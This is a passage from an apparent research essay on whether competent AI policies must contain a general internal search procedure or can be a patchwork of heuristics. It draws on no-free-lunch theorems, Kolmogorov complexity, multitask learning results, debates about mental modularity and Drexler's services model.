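2. Any pass mark up to that score admits every policy, including lookup tables and policies that always take the same action. Any higher pass mark admits none. So no policy stands out as competent, and the claim that competent policies share internal structure is empty.
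3. Competence therefore presupposes a task distribution that leaves out some environments or makes some more likely than others.
4. The fact that the distribution is restricted does not favour any particular kind of policy. That depends on which regularities the tasks share.
5. Any conclusion about what competent policies contain must therefore be argued from those regularities. To conclude that they contain one general search procedure, one has to show that the tasks are alike in what makes search work, and that separate heuristics would not do the job as cheaply.

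A preference for short policies doesn't help at the first step. If all policies score equally, selection can depend only on length, and "always choose A" is about as short as a policy can be. The compression argument therefore implies a policy with almost no internal structure when it is applied to all environments at once.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. He proves that the same system can qualify under one distribution and fail under another. The proof is elementary, since all the probability can go on a task the system does well or on one it does badly. Majumdar concludes that a claim to generality with no stated task distribution is undefined,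 a stronger charge than calling it false.

He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the theorem behind this claim requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5 per cent of tasks, the change must move more than 5 per cent of the probability onto tasks it fails. This makes the result much less alarming, though it doesn't affect his point about undefined claims.

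One of Majumdar's requirements is that experience on earlier tasks must improve performance on new ones, which he includes to exclude a "bag of independent skills". A definition can include this requirement, but then the claim that general systems reuse what they have learned is true by definition. That does not show whether a system that merely scores well on many tasks must reuse what it has learned.

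### What a general searcher needs from its tasks

The objection bears directly on the diversity model of Hubinger and colleagues. In that model, one searcher adds the same amount of optimization to every instance, and the effort needed to find that searcher doesn't rise with the number of instances. Blind search can do this for any collection of instances if it can score the candidates. Its description is also very short, because it only tries one candidate after another.

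Blind search takes too long. Over a closed set of problems with a million candidates and one solution, every method needs about 500,000 trials on average, and each extra bit of optimization roughly doubles the number. For a maze with 50 two-way junctions and a single correct route, blind search would need about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> trials. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, quotes a related remark by the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who finds worst-case problems too easy to be interesting because brute-force search is already worst-case optimal.

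A searcher that does better must rely on some regularity, and each theorem identifies one place where it needs it. First, the searcher has to predict what its actions will lead to, using knowledge that is either learned or built in. Wolpert's theorem implies that if the environment could be anything, past observations are no guide to actions it hasn't tried. Second, even with perfect predictions, it has to find a good plan among many. If it can only submit complete plans and receive their scores, Wolpert and Macready's theorem applies, and it needs some pattern in the scores, such as plans with similar steps having similar scores.

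The path-finder from the maze example has a map that reliably shows where each corridor leads, and it never has to score complete routes, because one dead end rules out every route that passes through it. The same method works in all thousand mazes, so the mazes are alike in the way that matters to a searcher, even though their correct routes have nothing in common.

But that likeness is an extra premise that the model does not supply. Over unrestricted environments, Hubinger and colleagues' claim that optimization looks the same everywhere is true only of blind search and of methods that do no better on average. For an efficient searcher, the constant cost is justified only if the policy can predict the results of its actions in the same way in every instance, and can discard bad plans early by the same kind of test. If some instances were mazes and others were locks that open only to one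 complete combination, the path-finder would be no use on the locks.

### What does not follow

The theorems don't show that real tasks lack structure. Wolpert and Macready say that the problems a practitioner faces are certainly not all equally likely. AISafety.info points out that an AI system has to work only in our universe, whose laws provide plenty of structure to exploit. The theorems even allow for the AI imagined in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, which prints out brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes, as if a whole world of researchers were thinking a thousand times faster than people do.

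These are good replies to anyone who thinks the theorems make highly capable AI impossible. They don't answer the objection about internal structure, which concerns what competent policies must contain, assuming they exist. In the oil example, the adjacent plots and the separate plots were equally regular, so knowing only that the oil follows some pattern wouldn't tell the driller where to drill. Saying that the universe has structure is too general in the same way.

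The theorems also don't show that real policies are patchworks. A heuristic depends on regularities just as much as a search does. The wall-follower works only in mazes without loops, and "repeat if rewarded, otherwise switch" works only when actions keep their value. Over all environments, a patchwork and a searcher have the same average performance. Anyone who claims that a patchwork is enough for real tasks therefore has to describe those tasks too.

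Toussaint tells his students that every method assumes something, and that they should challenge any speaker who claims to assume nothing. He also asks researchers working on general intelligence exactly which assumptions they make. For the physical world, he suggests assumptions such as objects in space and time, local interactions, and laws that stay the same when other things change. He offers these as thoughts and does not derive a competent policy's internal structure from them.

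### The dispute over "general" intelligence

The theorems came up again in a recent public argument about AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even human intelligence is specialised. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks at which they are hopeless. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player by human standards, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

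Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions of AGI that require success at anything computable conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. They make the same point in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better.

This argument differs from the theorems, which hold however much energy a system has. It also assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. The path-finder is a counterexample, since it can handle more mazes without becoming longer or performing worse. The dispute over whether to expect a shared search procedure or a patchwork is about whether real tasks permit this kind of reuse. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share an underlying structure, but add that it can do harm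 when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

The argument from computational complexity bears more directly on internal search. It concerns running time, which the search theorem leaves out. Standard planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so we have no reason to expect planning across arbitrary environments to take little computation. An agent that faces only some environments and goals can exploit their structure to avoid the worst cases.

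Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view in a post on X in December 2025, calling brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, since it can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

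Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to be the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They take general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans have neither. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

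They are right that such a system can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions, but the same is true of every finite system. There are about 2<sup>1.1 trillion</sup> ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs, and a system with 100 billion bits of memory can represent almost none of them. This limit applies whether the system contains one general procedure or a million special tricks. Hassabis's point doesn't settle the matter either, because a machine that could learn anything with unlimited time might still rely on a collection of heuristics in practice.

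Goldfeder and colleagues do not defend patchwork policies. They propose that the field aim for a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to fast learners as well, and they deal with this by counting only tasks that have "utility". They leave the definition of utility to others, so their paper too lacks a stated task distribution.

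They favour building such a system with general knowledge learned from unlabelled data and a world model for planning. They also expect it to need a hierarchy of specialised modules, because they doubt that a single system could adapt as humans do. They find this combination the most promising, but don't commit to any one architecture.

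## The reply that real tasks are simple enough for general methods to work

Goldfeder and colleagues left it to others to specify which tasks count. One answer, from an older reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, is that the tasks that actually occur are simple, meaning that short programs can produce them. If so, a learner that prefers simple answers might do well on all of them without special knowledge of any field.

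### A uniform average is mostly an average over noise

If the mushrooms in the earlier example have ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible kinds, and a list that marks each kind as poisonous or edible takes 1,024 bits. If the rule is "poisonous when the cap is red", a short program can print the whole list. Most lists have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than lists. At most one list in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list, so a list picked uniformly at random will almost certainly be noise.

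Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under the uniform assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the assumption seems absurd in any real situation. They think general learning needs only some structure in the environment, of any type.

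### Giving simple problems more weight

The universal distribution makes this idea precise. It gives a function *f*, such as a list of labels, the probability

*c* × 2<sup>−*K*(*f*)</sup>,

where *K*(*f*) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and *c* makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra bit of program halves the probability. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, defend this choice by starting from programs. If a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses, the chance that it produces *f* is roughly the figure above. They consider the assumption weak, since it requires only that some program generates the problem.

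Suppose 1,023 of the 1,024 kinds of mushroom have turned out to be edible. Under the uniform distribution, the last kind is still as likely to be poisonous as not. Under the universal distribution, it is about a thousand times more likely to be edible than poisonous, because a program that prints "edible" for every kind is shorter than one that makes an exception for the last kind. Specifying which kind is the exception usually takes about 10 extra bits.

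Lattimore and Hutter prove that a close relative of this distribution allows a free lunch. Their proof uses a learner that predicts 1 if every training label was 1, and otherwise gives a fixed answer. If the training set contains all but a fixed number of the inputs, the learner's average error is below one half once there are enough inputs. They call this result "extremely weak", and the learner's guaranteed advantage comes from a single pattern, in which every label is 1.

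Their second theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training examples. Let the function have complexity *K* over *n* simple inputs, and let a small random fraction *θ* of those inputs be the training set. The error rate on the other inputs is then at most about

2*K*/(*θn*).

If the function takes 500 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 of a million inputs, it gets at most about 1 per cent of the rest wrong. This estimate leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500. Noise takes about as many bits to describe as there are inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing for it.

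The learner needs no knowledge of the subject, but it needs representative examples. For example, if the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and the label is the first bit, a learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. The learner is also an idealisation, since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

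### Who has to justify the assumption

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that work of this kind simply assumes a particular prior and shows that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. He writes a search algorithm's performance as a sum over problems, multiplying each problem's probability by a measure of how the algorithm does on it. An algorithm therefore performs well if it is aligned with the problems that occur. A preference for short programs is one way to be aligned, and it needs support like any other. Wolpert observes that hardly any scientist would give up testing theories on new data. That practice must correspond to some prior too, but nobody has formalised it.

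Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think Wolpert has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so the assumption isn't neutral, and he hasn't justified it. They also criticise his opponents for accepting the burden and trying to show that the world as a whole is regular.

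In their view, a weaker theorem still holds. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit its data equally well. But many standard methods also take as input a model, a set of hypotheses chosen for the application. Learning theory can show that such a method does well relative to the model, which is enough to justify preferring cross-validation to its reverse.

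This is a good defence of learning algorithms, and it doesn't need the universal distribution. It is less useful for inferring what a competent policy contains, because the assumption about the tasks is now in the model, and someone has to choose a model for each application.

### Simple problems can be hard to search

The compression argument needs efficient search as well as successful prediction, and here the universal distribution helps much less.

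Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a free lunch for search when the set of options is large enough. Suppose oil lies under exactly one of a million plots of land. "The first plot" is a short description, while most plots take about 20 bits to specify. The universal distribution therefore makes the first plot more likely to have the oil than a typical plot, so a driller who starts there has an advantage.

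However, all of these maps are simple, since twenty bits and a short program describe any of them, while a random map takes about a million bits. Drilling a dry plot gives no clue to which other plot has the oil, so if every plot is equally likely, no method beats blind search. Everitt and colleagues show that the universal distribution gives maps of this type together at least a fixed share of the probability, however many plots there are. The expected number of attempts therefore grows in proportion to the number of plots, whatever the strategy.

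That share may be tiny. In a related bound, a search method with a 100-bit description gets a constant of about 2<sup>−100</sup>, so Everitt and colleagues regard the linear growth as mainly of theoretical interest. The example matters more for the compression argument than the bound does. The combination locks mentioned earlier are also very simple, so even if every task were simple, an efficient general search might not work on them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity can't by itself measure how hard a function is to optimise, and that a new criterion is needed.

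### Evidence from neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data are simple and that neural networks are biased towards simple answers. They start from the fact that any classifier can be used to compress labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of *q*, a standard code can store that label in about −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits. A good classifier therefore lets the labels be stored in few bits, but the total also includes the bits needed to describe the classifier.

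Random labels almost never have a short description, so no short classifier can predict them well. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take *n* data points with uniformly random labels from *C* classes. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier *p* satisfies

CE(*p*) ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2/*n*) × (*K*(*p*) + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *K*(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*) + *c*).

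Here CE(*p*) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q* over the data, measured in nats, and *c* is a small constant. A lower cross-entropy is better.

With a million random labels from two classes, guessing has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats per label. A classifier of 10,000 bits can improve on this by at most about 0.007 nats per label, ignoring small constants. A table that stored 10,000 of the labels and guessed the rest would gain the same amount, so a short classifier can do essentially no better on random labels than memorise some of them.

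Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained simple networks on a range of tabular datasets (rows of records with a category to predict) and compressed the trained networks. For most datasets, the network and its remaining errors together took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels. Image networks also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures. This is strong evidence against the uniform assumption, at least for datasets that researchers choose to study.

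In a second experiment, they gave tabular data to convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Each feature became one pixel, although neighbouring pixels then had no meaningful relation to each other. The tasks included predicting clicks and airline delays. The networks still did well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their performance. The bound says that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error rate on new data exceeds the training error by at most

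√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*)),

where *K* is the size of the network in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. For a 10,000-bit network and a million examples, that is about 6 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. With 10,000 examples it is 59 points, which is no use at all.

The remaining experiments tested language models that were already old in 2024. The researchers gave GPT-3, from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on from (2 + *i*) × *i*. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula for it in a small language with addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in the universal distribution. Larger versions favored simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

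GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 before any training. They made many copies with random weights and had each produce a sequence of ten binary symbols. Sequences that repeated a short pattern were exponentially more common than those with no short pattern. The preference was even stronger in trained copies. But repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, and a bias towards it is much narrower than a bias towards short programs in general.

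Goldblum and colleagues themselves accept that the computation limit Vendrov stressed prevents transformers from running many short algorithms that would generalise well. They cite earlier work in which transformers instead learned shortcuts that generalised poorly.

### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so changing the language changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. A few hundred bits hardly matter with a million labels, but they can matter a great deal when two policies are of similar length. In the example with ten maze builders, the patchwork took 3,500 bits and the path-finder 4,000. In a language with a built-in command for finding paths, the path-finder would take far fewer bits and become the shorter of the two.

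The choice of language can do more damage when a policy has to act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal distribution. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, which corrects a bad starting assumption, but an agent doesn't find out what the actions it avoided would have led to.

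Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however foolish, the prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. The weights can be set so that this environment has a probability of about 0.91. If rewards average between 0 and 1, departing is then worth at most 0.09. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from following the policy will therefore keep following it, and will never observe anything that would lower this probability.

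They also describe a programming language that brings back the no-free-lunch result. Suppose an agent has two actions and lives for *m* steps. Every program in this language starts with *m* arbitrary bits, and each 1 swaps the agent's two actions at the corresponding step. All strings of *m* bits have the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. The resulting distribution is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

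Both languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the second unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life, and they note that extra exploration can lessen the problem of bad priors. The examples still show that assuming simple environments are more likely is not enough to determine which policies are competent, and that one also has to say which languages are natural.

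The same difficulty affects Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter show that with a suitable choice of language, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weighting.

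### How long a general predictor must be

Even with the language fixed, a program needs more bits to be general over simple tasks. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a binary sequence and predict each next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on the time or data it uses.

For any predictor, there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the opposite of its prediction. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more. For example, a 4,000-bit predictor will fail on some sequence that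 a program of little more than 4,000 bits can generate.

This limits what "a short policy that handles all simple tasks" can mean. But it doesn't favour a patchwork, because Legg also constructs a single procedure that nearly achieves the minimum. This predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, and the predictor needs the number that never do to determine when to stop waiting. Storing this number takes about *n* bits, or roughly 1,021 when *n* is 1,000. Nearly all of the predictor's length is therefore this number, and the procedure that uses it is short.

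Complex tasks also don't always need complex predictors. A program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning. Some of the sequences that require a long predictor are constructed to make predictors fail, and the theorem doesn't show that similar sequences occur in practice.

### Simple tasks need not be similar tasks

Even if everyone agreed on a language and every real task were simple in it, the tasks might have nothing in common, and this is the most serious gap in the reply. Suppose a policy has to handle 1,000 tasks, and the shortest adequate rule for each is 300 bits long. If the rules have nothing in common, storing them all takes about 300,000 bits. If they are variations on one 300-bit rule, and each variation takes 20 bits to specify, 20,300 bits are enough. The individual tasks are equally simple in both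 cases. Simple rules can easily be unrelated, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> strings of 300 bits.

A learner that looks for the simplest rule can succeed on either collection by using examples of each task to find a rule for it. For the first collection, combining these rules gives a policy made of 1,000 unrelated parts. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, the general method is the base optimizer, and the policy it selects may not contain a general method.

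The experiments applying image networks to tabular data fit this description. The same kind of network could learn to predict clicks or airline delays, but this doesn't show that a network trained to predict delays has internal structure that would help it predict clicks. Goldblum and colleagues say that real datasets share structure "to a surprising extent". Their compression results establish only that the datasets are all simple, which is a weaker form of similarity.

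Their examples of a single learner also show that generality implies little about internal structure. They calculate that if a learner chose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a 99 per cent probability that the chosen model's error on new data was within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error. The chosen models could be completely different from one task to the next. To handle both small and large image datasets, they averaged the outputs of two separately trained networks, with a penalty for relying on the more flexible one. The combination did about as well as the better network on each dataset, but it is still two networks joined only at their outputs.

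GPT-3 supports the reply better, because a single trained network assigned higher probabilities to simpler sequences generated by many different formulas. But we can't tell from these probabilities whether it used one general procedure or many familiar patterns.

A defender could assume that the whole collection of tasks is simple. If one short set of physical laws underlies all the tasks, they may have a short joint description even if their separate rules look unrelated. However, a policy with limited time may be unable to derive the rules from the laws, and would then have to store each rule separately. Low complexity alone therefore doesn't determine whether the tasks' usable rules overlap.

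The reply supports a shared procedure most directly when the policy gets feedback during each task. A short policy can then contain a general learner and work out each task's rule from the feedback, even if the rules are unrelated. Legg's predictor does this by searching through programs that might explain the data, whereas the compression argument is about search through plans. The predictor is also far too slow to use, since it has to run every program up to a given length.

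## The case that different tasks need only a patchwork

The case for a patchwork starts from the possibility that simple tasks have nothing in common. Its defenders can grant that the world is orderly and that training favours short policies, as long as different tasks are orderly in different ways. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it stays at a steady angle in view, because thrown objects follow smooth curves. A shopkeeper can catch many wrong totals by adding up only the last digits, because of how decimal addition works. Neither rule helps with the other task, and neither requires comparing plans. If most tasks have a rule like this, a policy with one routine for each kind of task and a selector that recognises the kind could score as well as a general searcher and act much faster.

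### When each kind of task needs its own searcher

The diversity model described earlier assumes that one searcher serves all *N* instances of an environment. Suppose instead that the instances fall into *k* kinds, and that a searcher built for one kind is useless for the others. Training then has to pay the cost *f*(*x*) once for each kind, and every instance receives

(*P* − *k* × *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

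bits of optimization. This extension is an illustration and not a published result. With *f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>, as before, one more bit of search takes about 2*kx*/*N* bits of tuning away from each instance. It is worth adding until *x* reaches *N*/(2*k*). At that point the gain over a policy with no search is

*N*/(4*k*),

provided that the budget covers all the searchers, which requires *N*<sup>2</sup>/(4*k*) to be at most *P*. The table uses *N* = 100 and *P* = 10,000, so tuning alone would give each instance 100 bits.

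| Kinds (*k*) | Best *x* | Bits spent on searchers | Bits per instance | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 250 | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 100.25 | 0.25 |

The gain depends on the number of instances per kind. A maze searcher becomes more worthwhile with a thousand more mazes, but not with a thousand tasks that are each of a new kind. Both changes count as more "diversity." Hubinger and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call their definition of *N* somewhat vague. If an environment contains two categories of instances, each fairly uniform but very different from the other, it is unclear how to count. They suggest varying the diversity at one level and holding it constant at the others. In the extended model, the choice of level can decide the result.

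Searchers for different kinds of task would probably have something in common, such as a way to track which options they have tried. Suppose that 90 per cent of the resources each searcher needs can be shared across all kinds of task and 10 per cent are specific to one kind. Covering 100 kinds then takes 10.9 times *f*(*x*) in total, and the gain is about 2.3 bits, which is much better than 0.25 but still less than a tenth of what a fully general searcher would add.

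Two features of the model weaken its support for patchworks. First, each instance gets less tuning as the number of instances grows, so a small gain from search can still matter. With 1,000 instances of 100 kinds, search again adds only 2.5 bits, but that raises the total by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5. Second, the best policy in each row of the table does search. When *k* is 10, it is a patchwork of ten separate searchers, each a mesa-optimizer, so evidence against a single general search isn't necessarily evidence against search.

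### Counting the bits

A similar count shows when the patchwork is the shorter policy. Let the shared machinery take *S* bits, and let each task need *c* bits of settings to adapt that machinery to it. The settings for a general planner might include the rules of a game and a few hints about promising moves. The patchwork instead has a routine of *r* bits for each task and a selector of *G* bits. For *n* tasks, the patchwork is shorter if

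*nr* + *G* < *S* + *nc*.

When *r* is larger than *c*, the patchwork is shorter only if *n* is below (*S* − *G*)/(*r* − *c*). When the settings are as long as the routines and the selector is smaller than the shared machinery, the patchwork is shorter for any number of tasks.

The earlier maze example had *S* = 4,000, *r* = 300 and *G* = 500. Its settings took no bits, because each maze came with a map. The next table changes only the settings.

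| Settings per task (bits) | Number of tasks at which the lengths are equal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 200 | 35 |
| 290 | 350 |
| 300 or more | none |

The argument for shared machinery therefore needs both a large number of tasks and settings that are much shorter than the routines. The settings can be short if the tasks differ in only a few respects, or if the environment supplies the details at run time, as a map does for a maze and a rulebook might for a new board game. A physician has no complete list of what each treatment will do to each patient, so a planner for medicine would have to store a lot of medical knowledge, and settings might then make up most of its length.

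The selector has so far had a fixed size, which favours the patchwork, because a selector usually has to be longer when it has more routines to choose from. If it instead takes 200 bits plus 30 for each task, it is the same size as before at ten tasks. With 50-bit settings, the break-even point then falls only slightly, from 14 tasks to 13.6. It falls much further if tasks are hard to tell apart.

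### When tasks share a solution that learners can't find

Even if the tasks share a good solution, training may not find it. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved a result of this kind for classification with two labels. The learner receives *n* examples from each of *N* source tasks, and possibly some from a target task. It aims for low excess error on the target, meaning an error rate close to that of the best available classifier.

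Hanneke and Kpotufe study a setting that looks very favourable to sharing, because the same classifier is best for every task. The tasks differ only in how often each kind of input comes up and how noisy its labels are. Some tasks are still better guides to the target than others, which Hanneke and Kpotufe measure with a transfer exponent *ρ*. If a classifier has excess error *e* on a source task, its excess error on the target is at most a constant times *e*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. With an exponent of 2, 10,000 examples from the source are roughly as useful as only 100 from the target.

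The theorem applies when the labels are noisy, each source task has few examples and there are enough tasks. Under these conditions, a learner that doesn't know how the tasks are related can't be sure of benefiting from the source tasks. For any such learner, there is a collection of tasks on which its excess error shrinks no faster than the number of target examples alone would allow. A learner given a ranking of the tasks, from the best guide to the worst, can make this error arbitrarily small with enough tasks.

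A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the only open question is whether one kind of mushroom is poisonous, and every region of a very large world sends in two reports. In 100 regions, careful observers always report on this mushroom and label it correctly. In a billion other regions, each report has only a 1 per cent chance of being about this mushroom, and its label is then a coin toss. By chance, both reports are about this mushroom in about 100,000 of these regions. Both label it poisonous in around 25,000 of them, and both label it edible in another 25,000.

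The careful regions add 100 to the correct side, but chance alone typically produces a gap of more than 200 between the two sides. The best available guess is therefore right only about two-thirds of the time. Someone who knew which region was the most reliable could get the answer from its reports.

The example also shows why the theorem applies only when each task has few examples. If each region sent twenty reports, careless regions would almost never produce twenty about the doubtful kind, so the careful ones would stand out. Hanneke and Kpotufe require *n* to be less than 2/*β* − 1, where *β* runs from 0 for the noisiest labels to 1 for the cleanest. At *β* = 0.5, that allows at most two examples per task.

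*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) removed this limit. In its construction even the good tasks are noisy, so a learner can't tell from a single dataset, however large, whether the task is good. But the construction requires at least *n*<sup>*nβ*/(1−*β*)</sup> tasks. At *β* = 0.5 this is *n*<sup>*n*</sup>, or ten billion tasks with ten examples each. The paper leaves open whether a learner could do without extra information when there are fewer tasks.

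Sharing data can also hurt when there are only two tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two tasks that have the same best classifier, but the first has far more data. A classifier trained on the combined data does well on the first task but has an average excess error of at least 25 percentage points on the second. Training on only the second task's few examples works much better. So the best way to combine data depends on which task one cares about, even when the same classifier is best for every task.

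These results show that a shared solution does not guarantee that training will find and use it, but they do not show that real training fails in this way. Pooling all the data is close to the best any learner can do when *β* is 1, which includes every case where the correct label never varies, such as a maze with fixed walls. Pooling also works when a fixed share of the data comes from tasks that are good guides. The theorems are also limited to finding one classifier from many datasets. They do not cover tasks with different answers that depend on the same hidden features, which is the kind of sharing that would matter most for a policy's internal structure.

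### The same dispute about the human mind

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about people. The anthropologist Donald Symons wrote in *On the Use and Misuse of Darwinism in the Study of Human Behavior* (1992) that there is no general problem solver because there is no general problem, only particular ones. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, developed the point in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994), arguing that natural selection would have produced many specialised mechanisms for jobs such as choosing food, finding a mate and detecting cheats.

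They argued that the jobs have different standards of success, so what counts as an error in one is irrelevant in another. They also argued that a person can't learn some of the necessary facts from one lifetime's experience. The harm that inbreeding does to offspring, for example, becomes visible only across many families. Their other reason was that a mechanism with no built-in knowledge of its problem would face a combinatorial explosion of possible actions.

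The last reason bears most directly on internal search. It works well against blind search but is much weaker against the procedure Wentworth described, which derives heuristics from the constraints of each problem. The second reason is about knowledge, and a general procedure can use stored knowledge. The philosopher Richard Samuels made this point in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998), suggesting that the mind might hold many specialised bodies of information, like books in a library, and apply the same general mechanisms to all of them. In the count above, this would be shared machinery with long settings.

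Jerry Fodor, whose earlier book *The Modularity of Mind* had done much to make specialised mental mechanisms respectable, thought this programme took them too far. He accepted modules for perception and language, but held that deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows. *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) added an objection about how modules are selected. If one module handles social exchanges and another handles physical hazards, something has to identify which situations are social exchanges. That mechanism must deal with both sorts of situation, so it is less specialised than either module. If it also consists of modules, something must select among those too.

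The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005) that no dispatcher is needed. An enzyme floats among many molecules and acts only on those that fit it. Mental mechanisms could likewise share a pool of information, with each responding only to what matches its input conditions.

This removes the central dispatcher but not all of the selector's work. Each routine now needs its own test for when to act, and the tests must be good enough that the wrong routine rarely fires. The policy also needs a way to choose between two routines that respond to the same situation. The bits move from *G* into *r*, and whether the total is small depends on how easy the tasks are to recognise.

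### Drexler's many services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed an engineering version of the patchwork. Advanced AI could take the form of a growing collection of services that together could do everything people expect of a general intelligence. The LessWrong page on the idea describes a service as a system that does a particular job within fixed limits on its output, resources and time. An agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely has no such limits. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) cite Drexler's proposal as a possible way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, since each system would train on a narrow range of tasks.

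Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space like a tile, and broader services cover larger regions. His selector uses a trained network to turn a task's description into a long list of numbers, then looks up the services whose own lists are closest to it. The description could cover the type of job, the subject, the kind of output and limits such as how quickly the answer must arrive. Training would adjust both sets of lists together until closeness predicted how well a service would perform the task.

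This kind of lookup takes little computing power. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million lists within milliseconds on one processor. He also points out that neural networks already perform similar operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a small gating network sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks. He cites work in which this design increased a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

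That is a good answer to the worry that choosing among thousands of routines must be slow, but a weaker answer to Fodor. The lookup is simple because the network that produces the lists already represents very different tasks so that the relevant similarities show up as distances, and that representation is the hard part. This network serves every task, so a patchwork with Drexler's selector contains a large piece of shared machinery. But the machinery is for recognition, and it doesn't compare plans or need to under this design.

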